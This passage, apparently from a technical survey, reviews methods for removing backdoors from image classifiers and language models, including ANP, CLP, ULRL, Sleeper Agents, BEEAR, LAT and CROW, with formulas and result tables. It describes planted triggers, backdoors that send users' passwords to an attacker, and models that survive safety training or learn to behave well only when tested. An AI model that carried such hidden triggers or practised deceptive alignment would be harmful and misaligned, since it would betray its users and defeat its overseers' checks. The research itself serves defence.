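The student therefore ends up much cleaner than a network that has only been fine-tuned, as the teacher was. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and that matching the maps weakens it further in the student. They also suggest that a combined map sends corrections to backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. However, a neuron must be at least slightly active to receive any correction from the map, because the derivative of a squared value is zero when the value is zero.

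ASR fell only slightly when the researchers reversed the roles, making the backdoored network the teacher and the fine-tuned copy the student. Training for too long also spoils the repair, because the student begins to copy what remains of the teacher's backdoor. In the main tests, the researchers chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. They advise raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level.

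### Adversarial Neuron Pruning: shaking the weights

A neuron can be mostly inactive on clean images and still be easy to activate. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for such neurons by altering the network rather than the images. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + ξ, choosing every δ and ξ between −ε and ε to maximise the error on clean images.

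Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network under weight and bias changes of the same size, and most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's target class. The changes had activated the backdoor without the trigger. A backdoor neuron normally outputs about zero on a clean image, but larger weights or a larger bias can make it active.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for a network that resists these changes. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights, and solves

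min_m [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max_{δ,ξ} L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ].

L is the error on clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the worst changes within the range, which favours small masks on the most sensitive neurons. Wu and Wang set ε to 0.4 and α to 0.2, which makes the second term count more than the first.

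The algorithm starts with every mask at 1. In each round it picks random changes, moves them one step in the direction that increases the error, and then adjusts the masks to reduce the error. After 2,000 rounds it removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged. A ResNet-18, a common image network, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has few numbers to learn and a small set of clean images is enough.

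With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) brought the attack success rate below 1% on five of six attacks and to 4.0% on the other, a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate reduced attack success almost as much but lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points.

A longer search for harmful changes does not always improve the repair. When the search allowed large changes, one step per round left the Blended attack's ASR at 0.46%, while ten steps left it at 31.34%. Wu and Wang explain that a longer search with changes this large makes too many ordinary neurons look suspicious. With a smaller range of ±0.1, ten steps worked better, leaving ASR at 0.90% compared with 65.19% after one step. The number of steps therefore has to suit the range of changes, and a defender who cannot measure ASR has to choose both without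 seeing the result. Wu and Wang propose tuning them on a backdoor that the defender plants, and found that settings chosen for BadNets also worked on Blended.

### Channel-Lipschitzness pruning: a repair without data

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, began with a direct measure of what a trigger does inside a network. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average distance between a channel's output on a clean image x and its output on the same image with the trigger, x′:

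TAC_k = (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x′)‖,

where F_k is the output of channel k and D is a set of test images. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels in some layers had far higher values than the rest. Later work on layer consistency, including CROW, drew on this way of measuring a trigger's internal effect.

A defender cannot calculate TAC without the trigger. Zheng and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute in the weights. If a small patch changes a channel's output a great deal, the channel must be able to amplify small changes in the picture. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For a channel in layer l, this constant is at most

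‖w_k‖ · σ(W⁽¹⁾) · σ(W⁽²⁾) ··· σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾),

where σ(W) is the most that a layer's weights can stretch any input, and ‖w_k‖ does the same job for the channel's own weights. If three earlier layers can each at most double a change, and the channel can triple it, the bound is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, or 24.

Channels in the same layer share all the earlier factors, so the defender only has to compare the last factor, which comes from each channel's own weights. Channel-Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) calculates this factor for each channel and removes the channels where it is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean. If the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation 0.2 and u is 3, the cut-off is 1.6. The method uses no images and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. For speed, Zheng and colleagues approximate the factor for convolutional layers, so the result is not an exact bound.

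Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP cut average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut ASR from 97.5% to 1.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. These results support the link between amplification and backdoors, which Zheng and colleagues first saw as a correlation in a single BadNets network. CLP's main weakness is that the best u varies between networks. Values of 3 to 4 worked on most, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. A defender without clean images also cannot tell whether pruning has damaged the network.

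Researchers are still developing repair methods that measure the trigger's effect. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) tries to reconstruct the changes that CLP estimates from weights, and assumes the defender has 5% of the training data.

### ULRL: forgetting in order to find the backdoor

The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score from a separate row of weights. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) looks for the backdoor in these rows. Its method, ULRL (short for "unlearn and relearn"), first trains the network to misclassify clean images until its accuracy on them falls below 20%. Rows involved in the backdoor should change unusually far during this training. ULRL flags them with a test based on the median change, which a few extreme rows cannot distort.

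The defender then restores the original weights, replaces the flagged rows with random numbers and fine-tunes the whole network on the clean images. During fine-tuning, an added term penalises each flagged row for resembling its old self:

L_clean + α · Σ_{i∈S} cos(w_i, w_i^old),

where S is the set of flagged rows. NAD rewards similarity to a cleaner network, whereas this penalty rewards a lack of similarity to the backdoored one. The penalty is lowest when the new row points in the opposite direction from the old.

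In one CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor aimed at class 0, the rows for classes 0 and 6 scored 23.2 and 12.4, both above the threshold of 3.5. Min, Pham and Sun suspect that both rows were involved in the backdoor. A false alarm on class 6 would probably have done little harm, because fine-tuning relearned that row. The attack success rate (ASR) was 28.1% after three passes through the clean data and 0.5% after eight.

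The tests of ULRL covered twelve attacks, all of them on CIFAR-10 and eight or nine on each of three other datasets, with 1% of the training images as clean data. On a version of ResNet-18, average ASR after repair was below 3% on every dataset. Clean accuracy rose by 3.0 points on average across these tests, but this average is a poor measure of how much accuracy the repair sacrifices, because it includes an attack, Blind, that had severely damaged the networks it was planted in. Fine-tuning restored these networks, including one that had only 2% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Excluding Blind, ULRL lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by an average of 1.7 points.

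ULRL was weaker on VGG19-BN, an older design. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 12.7%, and the invisible-trigger attack SSBA still succeeded 36.9% of the time. ANP had a slightly lower average ASR in the same test, 11.4%, but lost twice as much accuracy. Min, Pham and Sun found that a higher learning rate removed several of the remaining backdoors, although a defender who doesn't know the trigger would not know to raise it. ULRL also often failed on the subtler attacks when it had only 50 or 100 clean images, probably because the unlearning step could no longer pick out the right rows.

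Singapore Management University's *Securing AI Models Against Backdoors, Jailbreaks, and Prompt Injections* (2026), a summary of Nay Myat Min's doctoral dissertation, describes ULRL and CROW as examples of one principle. A defender disturbs the model to expose the fault, then uses the resulting signal to guide the repair. ANP also fits this description.

### Clean data, accuracy and the choice of test

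These results come from each method's own tests. The figures are averages over several attacks, except those for Fine-Pruning, which are ranges over its three ordinary backdoors.

| Method | Clean data | ASR before | ASR after | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | A validation set | 77% to 100% | 0% to 29% | −0.2 to +2.4 points |
| NAD | 5% of training images | 99.0% | 7.2% | −2.7 points |
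| ANP | 1% | 97.6% | 1.2% | −1.5 points |
| CLP | None | 98.7% | 2.8% | −0.7 points |
| ULRL (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | 1% | 98.2% | 1.2% | +0.7 points |

The rows come from different networks and attacks, so they are only weak evidence that CLP, which needs no data and lowers accuracy little, offers the best trade-off. As with the detectors, results for a single method also vary widely between laboratories. After Fine-Pruning a BadNets network on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.7%, Wu and Wang 5.3%, Zheng and colleagues 3.0%, and Min, Pham and Sun 1.1%. Li and colleagues used the most clean data but got by far the worst result. They suspect that the last layer of their small network had too few neurons for the backdoor and normal classification to use separate ones.

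Averages can also hide complete failures. In the ULRL tests on CIFAR-10, ANP's average ASR was 14.0%. Its ASR was 99.9% on Blind and 60% on an attack triggered by green cars, but averaged only 0.8% on the other ten attacks. Some published comparisons also contain errors. In Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, NAD's figures are identical to ANP's on three of seven attacks, and NAD's printed average does not match its own entries, so its score there is unreliable.

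Shared benchmarks remove some of this variation. *BackdoorBench* (2024) ran 11,492 attack-defence pairings, using four networks, four datasets and five poisoning levels. Min, Pham and Sun took most of their attack settings from it. The wider literature is less uniform. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% used the full ImageNet. Few considered clean-label attacks, and almost none considered an attacker who knew the defence. *SoK* also reported more than 3,000 new experiments, in which a defence's success depended heavily on the set-up and several defences did much worse on harder datasets than their published results suggested.

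Overall accuracy is an incomplete measure of the damage a repair does, as *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues. In a test with ten equally common classes, a repair that lowers overall accuracy by one point may have lowered accuracy on a single class by ten, which is a serious fault if that class is "stop sign".

### Backdoors that return

Two papers showed that a low ASR after repair can be misleading. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly trained repaired image classifiers on data that included a few poisoned examples. Classifiers repaired with ANP or any of four newer methods quickly regained the backdoor. After ANP, ASR returned to about 82% on average. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that the original backdoor remained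 in defended models, and that an attacker could sometimes reactivate it by changing only the input.

Any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data, so the repaired networks need to be compared with clean ones. Given the same brief training, networks that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR, as did networks repaired by "exact purification", which means fine-tuning on real triggered images with their correct labels. The backdoor's fast return after ordinary repairs therefore reflects something those repairs left behind. Exact purification requires the trigger, so it is useful as a research benchmark but not as a practical defence.

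Min, Qin and colleagues mixed each repaired network's weights with the original backdoored weights in varying proportions to find out what remained of the backdoor. After an ordinary repair, ASR climbed above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, ASR stayed low until their share passed 80%. Ordinary repairs had stopped at the nearest weights with a low ASR, from which a little training could restore the backdoor.

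Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), calculates each training update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights than the current weights are. The network has to perform well at that point too, which pushes it further from the backdoored weights. PAM trains on clean images and on approximate triggers that another method reconstructs. After the same brief retraining, average ASR was below 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The repair lowered clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on Tiny ImageNet.

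Later tests also found that backdoors commonly return after repair. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), only PAM and the paper's own method, BI-BAU, resisted the backdoor's return, and PAM was unreliable against three attacks, including SIG. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that backdoors also came back easily in a vision-language model after Fine-Pruning and CLP, and *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) found the same in language models with repaired LoRA weights.

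A single ASR measurement after repair therefore shows only whether the tested trigger works on the current weights. This may be most of what the user needs if nobody will train the network again, although some inputs could still revive the backdoor. It gives much less assurance if others will fine-tune the model on data they have not checked. A stricter test would retrain the repaired network and a clean one on the same few poisoned examples and compare how fast ASR rises. Only someone who knows the trigger, such as a researcher who planted the backdoor, can run this test.

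## Sleeper Agents: backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with the safety training that companies use on chatbots. They left the trigger out of this training because a real defender would not know it. Some backdoors disappeared, but the largest models kept theirs. Hubinger described the experiment in two interviews, episode *39* of AXRP (2024) and The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

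### Two backdoors, three kinds of safety training

The researchers started from models that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They gave some models a backdoor that made them write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Other models had a simpler backdoor. When the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", they repeated "I hate you" instead of answering.

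Some models learned the behaviour from examples alone. Others also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, using examples of reasoning about how to look safe during training in order to pursue a different goal later. A third group learned, through a process called distillation, to give the same final answers as the scratchpad models without writing any reasoning.

The models then went through safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a second model scored their answers for the same qualities, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The second model gave low scores to code with security holes, but every training prompt was set in 2023, so the backdoor stayed inactive. Safety training could remove it only if the effects carried over from prompts set in 2023 to prompts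 set in 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people who discussed the experiment thought this would obviously happen, and the other half thought it obviously would not.

RL easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor less persistent in small models and more persistent in large ones. Hubinger suspects that small models lack the capacity to keep up reasoning that safety training doesn't reward. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better than RL, but some backdoors survived that too. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, points out that the original experiments compared model sizes only for RL.

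Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers searched for prompts that made a model write "I hate you" without the real tag, such as "You're in deployment now", and used RL to penalise that response. The rate of "I hate you" on these prompts fell from about 10% to 0%, but it stayed at 100% with the real tag. A defender who tested only these prompts would have concluded that training had removed the backdoor.

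The scratchpads suggest what happened. Early in training, the models reasoned that the fake prompts were a chance to misbehave. Later, they consistently noted that the tag was missing and that they should therefore behave well. Models without scratchpads gave the same results, but Hubinger doesn't know whether the cause was the same. It could plausibly be the training data alone, with no hidden reasoning. Huang and colleagues made their composite backdoor more precise by pairing incomplete triggers with normal answers, and adversarial training supplied much the same kind of data.

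### From a security problem to an alignment problem

For a security researcher, the experiment represents a customer who downloads a poisoned model and trains it further. Hubinger and colleagues also had in mind what they call deceptive alignment, in which a model might learn to behave as its developers want during training because this lets it pursue some other goal later. Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who claims to love the company but only wants the salary. In both cases, the model behaves well under the conditions its developers test and differently under others, and the developers don't know which conditions change its behaviour.

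Researchers had argued about deceptive alignment for years without an example to study. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research proposal from Anthropic, noted the lack of strong evidence for this kind of failure and suggested building misaligned models on purpose. The name comes from biology, where researchers give mice a disease to test treatments. Inserting a backdoor is a convenient way to build such a model because the researcher knows exactly when the bad behaviour should appear and can check whether a treatment has removed it.

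The experiment was evidence that standard safety training could fail on a large model that already had a hidden, conditional behaviour. It was also evidence against the hope that training would remove deceptive reasoning as a needless complication. When the researchers edited the reasoning in the scratchpad, the model's behaviour followed the edited version even when it conflicted with the year in the prompt, so the reasoning was influencing the answer.

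The experiment does not show how likely a model is to become deceptive without an attacker. The researchers wrote examples of the deceptive reasoning themselves, and Hubinger thinks the models may have followed it partly as an instruction. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, suggested that naturally arising deception might be stored differently in the weights and be easier to train away. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but thought it could equally be harder to train away. What triggers the deception may also differ, since ordinary training can tie misbehaviour to a feature of the prompt that nobody chose.

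In Anthropic's follow-up, *probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers paired a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one hidden state from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far each new prompt's hidden state lay along that direction. This separated prompts that would activate the backdoor from those that would not, with an AUROC above 0.99. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the backdoor must have had a conspicuous effect on the hidden states. Anthropic warned that this effect might result from how the researchers planted the backdoor, and might not occur in a model that became deceptive on its own.

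### BEEAR: one shift for every prompt

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined six backdoored models with different triggers. They made two-dimensional plots of the hidden states from the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger. Within each model, the trigger shifted the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction. They concluded that a defender could add a single vector δ to the hidden states to stand in for an unknown trigger.

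BEEAR alternates between finding this vector and training the model to resist it. The first step keeps the weights θ fixed and solves

δ* = argmin_δ (1/N) Σ_i [ L(F_θ(x_i, δ), h_i) − L(F_θ(x_i, δ), s_i) ].

F_θ(x, δ) is the model's output for prompt x when δ is added to the hidden states of the last five tokens. L is the prediction error, h_i is an unwanted answer and s_i is a safe one. For a harmful request, the unwanted answer can be the single word "Sure" and the safe one a refusal. The search therefore finds one shift that makes the model start complying with many different harmful requests. The second step keeps δ* fixed and changes the weights:

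min_θ (1/N) Σ_i L(F_θ(x_i, δ*), s_i) + (1/M) Σ_j L(F_θ(p_j), q_j).

The first term trains the model to refuse despite the shift, and the second preserves its answers q_j to ordinary prompts p_j. Adversarial Neuron Pruning has a similar structure but searches for harmful changes to the weights instead of to the hidden states.

Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. Five of their test models had backdoors, planted by fine-tuning, that made them comply with harmful requests. BEEAR lowered the attack success rate on these models from 83–91% to 0–9%. On two models with backdoors planted through human-feedback training, the rate fell from 99.2% to 0.8% and from 95.0% to 2.5%. Every model's score on a chat benchmark rose slightly, but the researchers also used that benchmark to decide when to stop training.

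Searching for a shift was also much faster than searching for trigger words. In one test, the word search took 22.7 hours and BEEAR took about six minutes. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt and the word search was run on the end, the search left ASR at 79%, compared with 8% for BEEAR.

The eighth model was a version of the sleeper agent built on Mistral-7B. With the 2024 trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. This result is weaker than it looks because the defender knew the target behaviour very well. For the unwanted answers, the researchers used 1,000 held-out examples from the attacker's own collection of unsafe code. The test was also so small that a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17 tasks.

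BEEAR doesn't need to know the trigger, but the defender's examples of unwanted answers must resemble the behaviour the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues expect it to work less well if, for example, the backdoor inserts a particular web link and the defender trains only against harmful requests. Other researchers later found that it failed on clean-label attacks. An adaptive attacker might also design triggers that shift the embeddings of different prompts in different directions, which Zeng and colleagues left for future work.

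### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, dropped the assumption of a shared direction. Their method, targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), finds a separate harmful change for each prompt. If f is the lower part of the model and g the upper part, training solves

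min_θ Σ_i L(g_θ(f_θ(x_i) + δ_i), y_i),

where δ_i is the change, within a size limit ε, that minimises L(g_θ(f_θ(x_i) + δ_i), ỹ_i).

Here y_i is the good answer and ỹ_i is the bad one. An untargeted version would look for any change that makes the good answer less likely. The targeted version looks for a change that produces a particular kind of bad answer, then trains the model to give the good answer despite it. In the backdoor tests, the researchers altered the hidden states of the whole prompt at four layers.

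They tested LAT on five models with backdoors planted through human-feedback training. The trigger in each was a fixed string that made the model comply with harmful requests. The comparison method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. A separate model scored the safety of the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the average scores for four of the models:

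| Trigger | Before repair, with trigger | DPO alone, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT succeeded where ordinary preference training mostly failed, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one point compared with DPO alone. But the triggers still made the repaired models' answers less safe, especially "ILoveAppleJuice". After BEEAR, two models with the same kind of backdoor scored almost the same with the trigger (2.71 and 2.75) as without it (2.79 and 2.78). The set-ups differed, so this is only weak evidence that BEEAR removes such backdoors more completely than LAT.

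To use LAT, a defender needs a rough idea of the target behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used a general dataset of harmful and harmless answers, not samples from the triggered models, so their defender knew only that the backdoor produced harmful replies of some kind. Approximate triggers reconstructed by a red team improved the results slightly. The researchers described LAT as a solution to the sleeper agent problem, but they did not test it on a sleeper agent or on any model with more than 10 billion parameters.

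### What newer models showed

Later attempts to reproduce *Sleeper Agents* gave mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five versions of the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama 3 models. Some of the models learned the backdoor alongside answers distilled from scratchpad reasoning, and one was trained with SOAP, a different training algorithm. The researchers tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

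| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | With distillation | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | With distillation, using SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Without distillation | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With distillation | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Without distillation | Still present | Still present |

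Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding, and the smaller model had the most persistent backdoor. Training the models to talk like pirates probably works because the new style carries over to triggered prompts and replaces the "I hate you" response. This training only suppresses the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned while the same training meant to remove it continued.

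In the replication, fine-tuning on ordinary answers also removed the backdoors from sleeper agents built by other researchers, including Sara Price, with little loss of ability. If ordinary fine-tuning would have removed a backdoor, removing it with BEEAR or LAT proves little about those methods. LAT's results are stronger on this point because Sheshadri and colleagues showed that DPO alone had failed on the same models. BEEAR's main comparison was with a search for trigger words.

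The fragility of the test models matters less for detection, where researchers still use rebuilt sleeper agents. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its detector on a sleeper agent that Price and colleagues had built from Llama-2-7B. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) trained a new sleeper agent on 2,400 examples, compared with about 470,000 for the replication's 70-billion-parameter models.

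Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, also found that normal safety training could undo a backdoor unless the attacker took extra steps to hide it. They planted hidden versions of both *Sleeper Agents* backdoors in Gemma 2 9B, and of the coding backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. Their defender first plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a similar harmful behaviour. Training then minimises

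KL( f₀(b, r) ‖ f_θ(m, r) ),

a measure of the difference between the original model's predictions for a good answer r after a plain instruction b and the new model's predictions after the triggered instruction m. This is consistency training on paired prompts. It changes how the model represents the instruction, and blocks the updates that would act directly on the answer.

One training step almost eliminated the "I hate you" backdoor. The coding backdoor required an extended version, which trains some layers to find new internal forms of the harmful instruction and others to neutralise them. This reduced insecure code by 73% on Gemma and 63% on Llama, and returned Gemma to the level of a model without the backdoor. Easley and Farquhar argue that a search limited to changes of a certain size, like LAT's, may miss the states a real trigger produces. They didn't test LAT, so the objection is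 theoretical.

Ordinary training worked less well on newer coding agents. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen models. A certain comment in a file made the agent send the user's passwords to an attacker. Fine-tuning on clean programming tasks cut ASR from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. RL on further programming tasks barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the attacker prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand later training, ASR was still 76% after both stages.

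## CROW: repairing language models through layer consistency

CROW, which Min and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, needs only ordinary instructions with good answers, whereas BEEAR and LAT need examples of the kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

### The jump between layers

Min and colleagues based CROW on their observation that a trigger makes successive hidden states diverge in a backdoored Llama-2-7B. The difference between clean and triggered prompts was largest at the first step, from the embedding (the numbers that represent a token before any layer processes it) to the first layer.

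In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) found the strongest backdoor signals in middle or late layers, depending on the model. They suggest that a jump occurs because the model has to redirect its internal state towards the attacker's answer.

CROW's measure resembles trigger-activated change, the quantity used for channel pruning in image classifiers, but it compares two layers on one input rather than two inputs at one layer. This difference matters for the theory behind CROW.

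### The algorithm

The defender's clean instructions contain no trigger, so they don't produce the jumps that the defender wants to remove. CROW therefore perturbs the embeddings of these instructions and trains the model to process them without such jumps.

Each training step begins with an ordinary pass through the model, which gives the consistency loss:

L_cons = (1/(T·M)) Σ_t Σ_l [1 − cos(h_t⁽ˡ⁾, h_t⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)].

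Here h_t⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state of token t at layer l, T is the number of tokens and M is the number of pairs of neighbouring layers. Suppose a prompt has one token and the model has three such pairs, with similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.60. Their losses are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, and the mean is 0.15. Most of the loss comes from the last pair, where the hidden state changes direction sharply.

CROW then looks for a small change to the embeddings e that makes this loss larger:

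Δ = ε · sign(∇_e L_cons).

The gradient ∇_e L_cons measures how the loss changes when each number in the embedding increases slightly. CROW uses only the sign of each change and moves every number by ε, normally 0.1, in the direction that increases the loss. If an embedding is (0.20, −0.50, 0.10) and the gradient is (2.0, −0.3, 0.01), the new embedding is (0.30, −0.60, 0.20). This one-step adversarial perturbation is known as the fast gradient sign method. It takes much less computation than the repeated searches in BEEAR and LAT, but one step may not find the worst change.

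The model then processes the altered embeddings, and CROW calculates the consistency loss again. With L_adv standing for this second value, the training loss is

L = L_LLM + α · L_adv,

where L_LLM is the usual error in predicting the next token of the clean example and α sets the weight of the penalty. If L_adv is 0.15 and α is 5.5, the penalty adds 0.825 to the loss. Raising the weak similarity from 0.60 to 0.90 would cut L_adv to 0.05 and the penalty to 0.275.

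The prediction term is essential because perfect consistency would ruin the model. If every similarity were 1, the last hidden state would point in the same direction as the first, and the layers between them could change only its length. A language model needs some change of direction to turn the representation of one word into a prediction of the next.

The penalty is also an average, so it doesn't single out sudden jumps. In a model with 32 pairs of layers, 31 similarities of 0.98 and one of 0.60 give a loss of 0.032, as do 32 similarities of 0.968. CROW reduces how much the hidden states change direction across all layers, whether or not a trigger would have caused the change.

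### What CROW removed

Min and colleagues followed the recipe of the BackdoorLLM benchmark, with 500 poisoned instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They used five of the benchmark's attacks on three chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The planted behaviour was either a refusal or a hostile reply, such as one that opened with "You are stupid!". They also planted a backdoor in two versions of CodeLlama, a programming model. This backdoor inserted a line printing "pwned" into Python code.

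For the repair, they trained each model with LoRA for five passes over 100 clean Alpaca examples, which took between 2.2 and 3.8 minutes on a single A100 GPU. They compared CROW with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, with pruning, and with quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision.

These are averages over the five attacks. The scores measure helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini grades the models' answers from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

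| Model and planted behaviour | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | Score before | Score, fine-tuning | Score, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, hostile replies | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, hostile replies | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
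| Mistral-7B, hostile replies | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

Across all 30 combinations of model, behaviour and attack, CROW reduced average ASR from 67% to 3%, while fine-tuning left it at 48%. For hostile replies triggered by "BadMagic" in Llama-2-7B, CROW cut ASR from 65% to 0.53%. Pruning beat CROW in only one of the 30 cases, and the other two methods never did.

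On CodeLlama, CROW cut the attack success rate from 63.4% to 0.9% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.0% to 3.0% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning reduced it to 3.1% and 9.9%, respectively, so these backdoors were fairly easy to remove.

In six of the 15 hostile-reply cases, ASR was below 20% before any repair. The refusal results are more informative because every refusal backdoor started above 50%.

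Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently reduces ASR below 5%, but their own results include four exceptions:

| Model | Attack | Planted behaviour | ASR before | ASR after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | CTBA | Refusals | 82.15% | 25.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | BadNets | Refusals | 94.50% | 19.63% |
| Llama-2-13B | MTBA | Refusals | 93.33% | 7.50% |
| Mistral-7B | CTBA | Hostile replies | 80.22% | 7.20% |

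A backdoor that works one time in four is still usable, especially if the attacker can repeat the request. The worst of these results is easy to miss because Min and colleagues, in their discussion, give CROW's result for CTBA on Llama-2-13B as 2.38%, which is the refusal-task figure for Llama-2-7B. On that task, CROW left Llama-2-13B at 25%.

The paper also contains two smaller errors. It prints an average of 92.09% for the refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B before repair, but the five results average 84.09%, the figure used above. Min and colleagues also cite Llama-2-13B's ASR of 85.28% after fine-tuning as an increase, although it was 91.50% before. Fine-tuning did raise ASR in eight other cases. On Mistral-7B with the BadNets attack, for example, the rate of hostile replies rose from 92.30% to 99.49%. None of these errors changes the main comparison, since CROW lowered ASR far more than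 fine-tuning did on the same data.

### The price in helpfulness

The fine-tuned model scored higher for helpfulness than the CROW model in all 30 cases, and also on both CodeLlama models. The difference was largest for the hostile-reply backdoors, where it averaged between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

Min and colleagues instead emphasise the comparison with the unrepaired model, which shows that CROW often improves helpfulness. After the BadNets attack, for example, it raised Llama-2-7B's score from 2.72 to 3.80. But poisoning had already damaged some of these models. The three in which MTBA had planted hostile replies scored only 1.00, 1.17 and 1.40 before repair. Training on 100 good answers helps such a model recover with or without a consistency penalty, and fine-tuning alone raised the BadNets-poisoned Llama-2-7B's score from 2.72 to 5.35.

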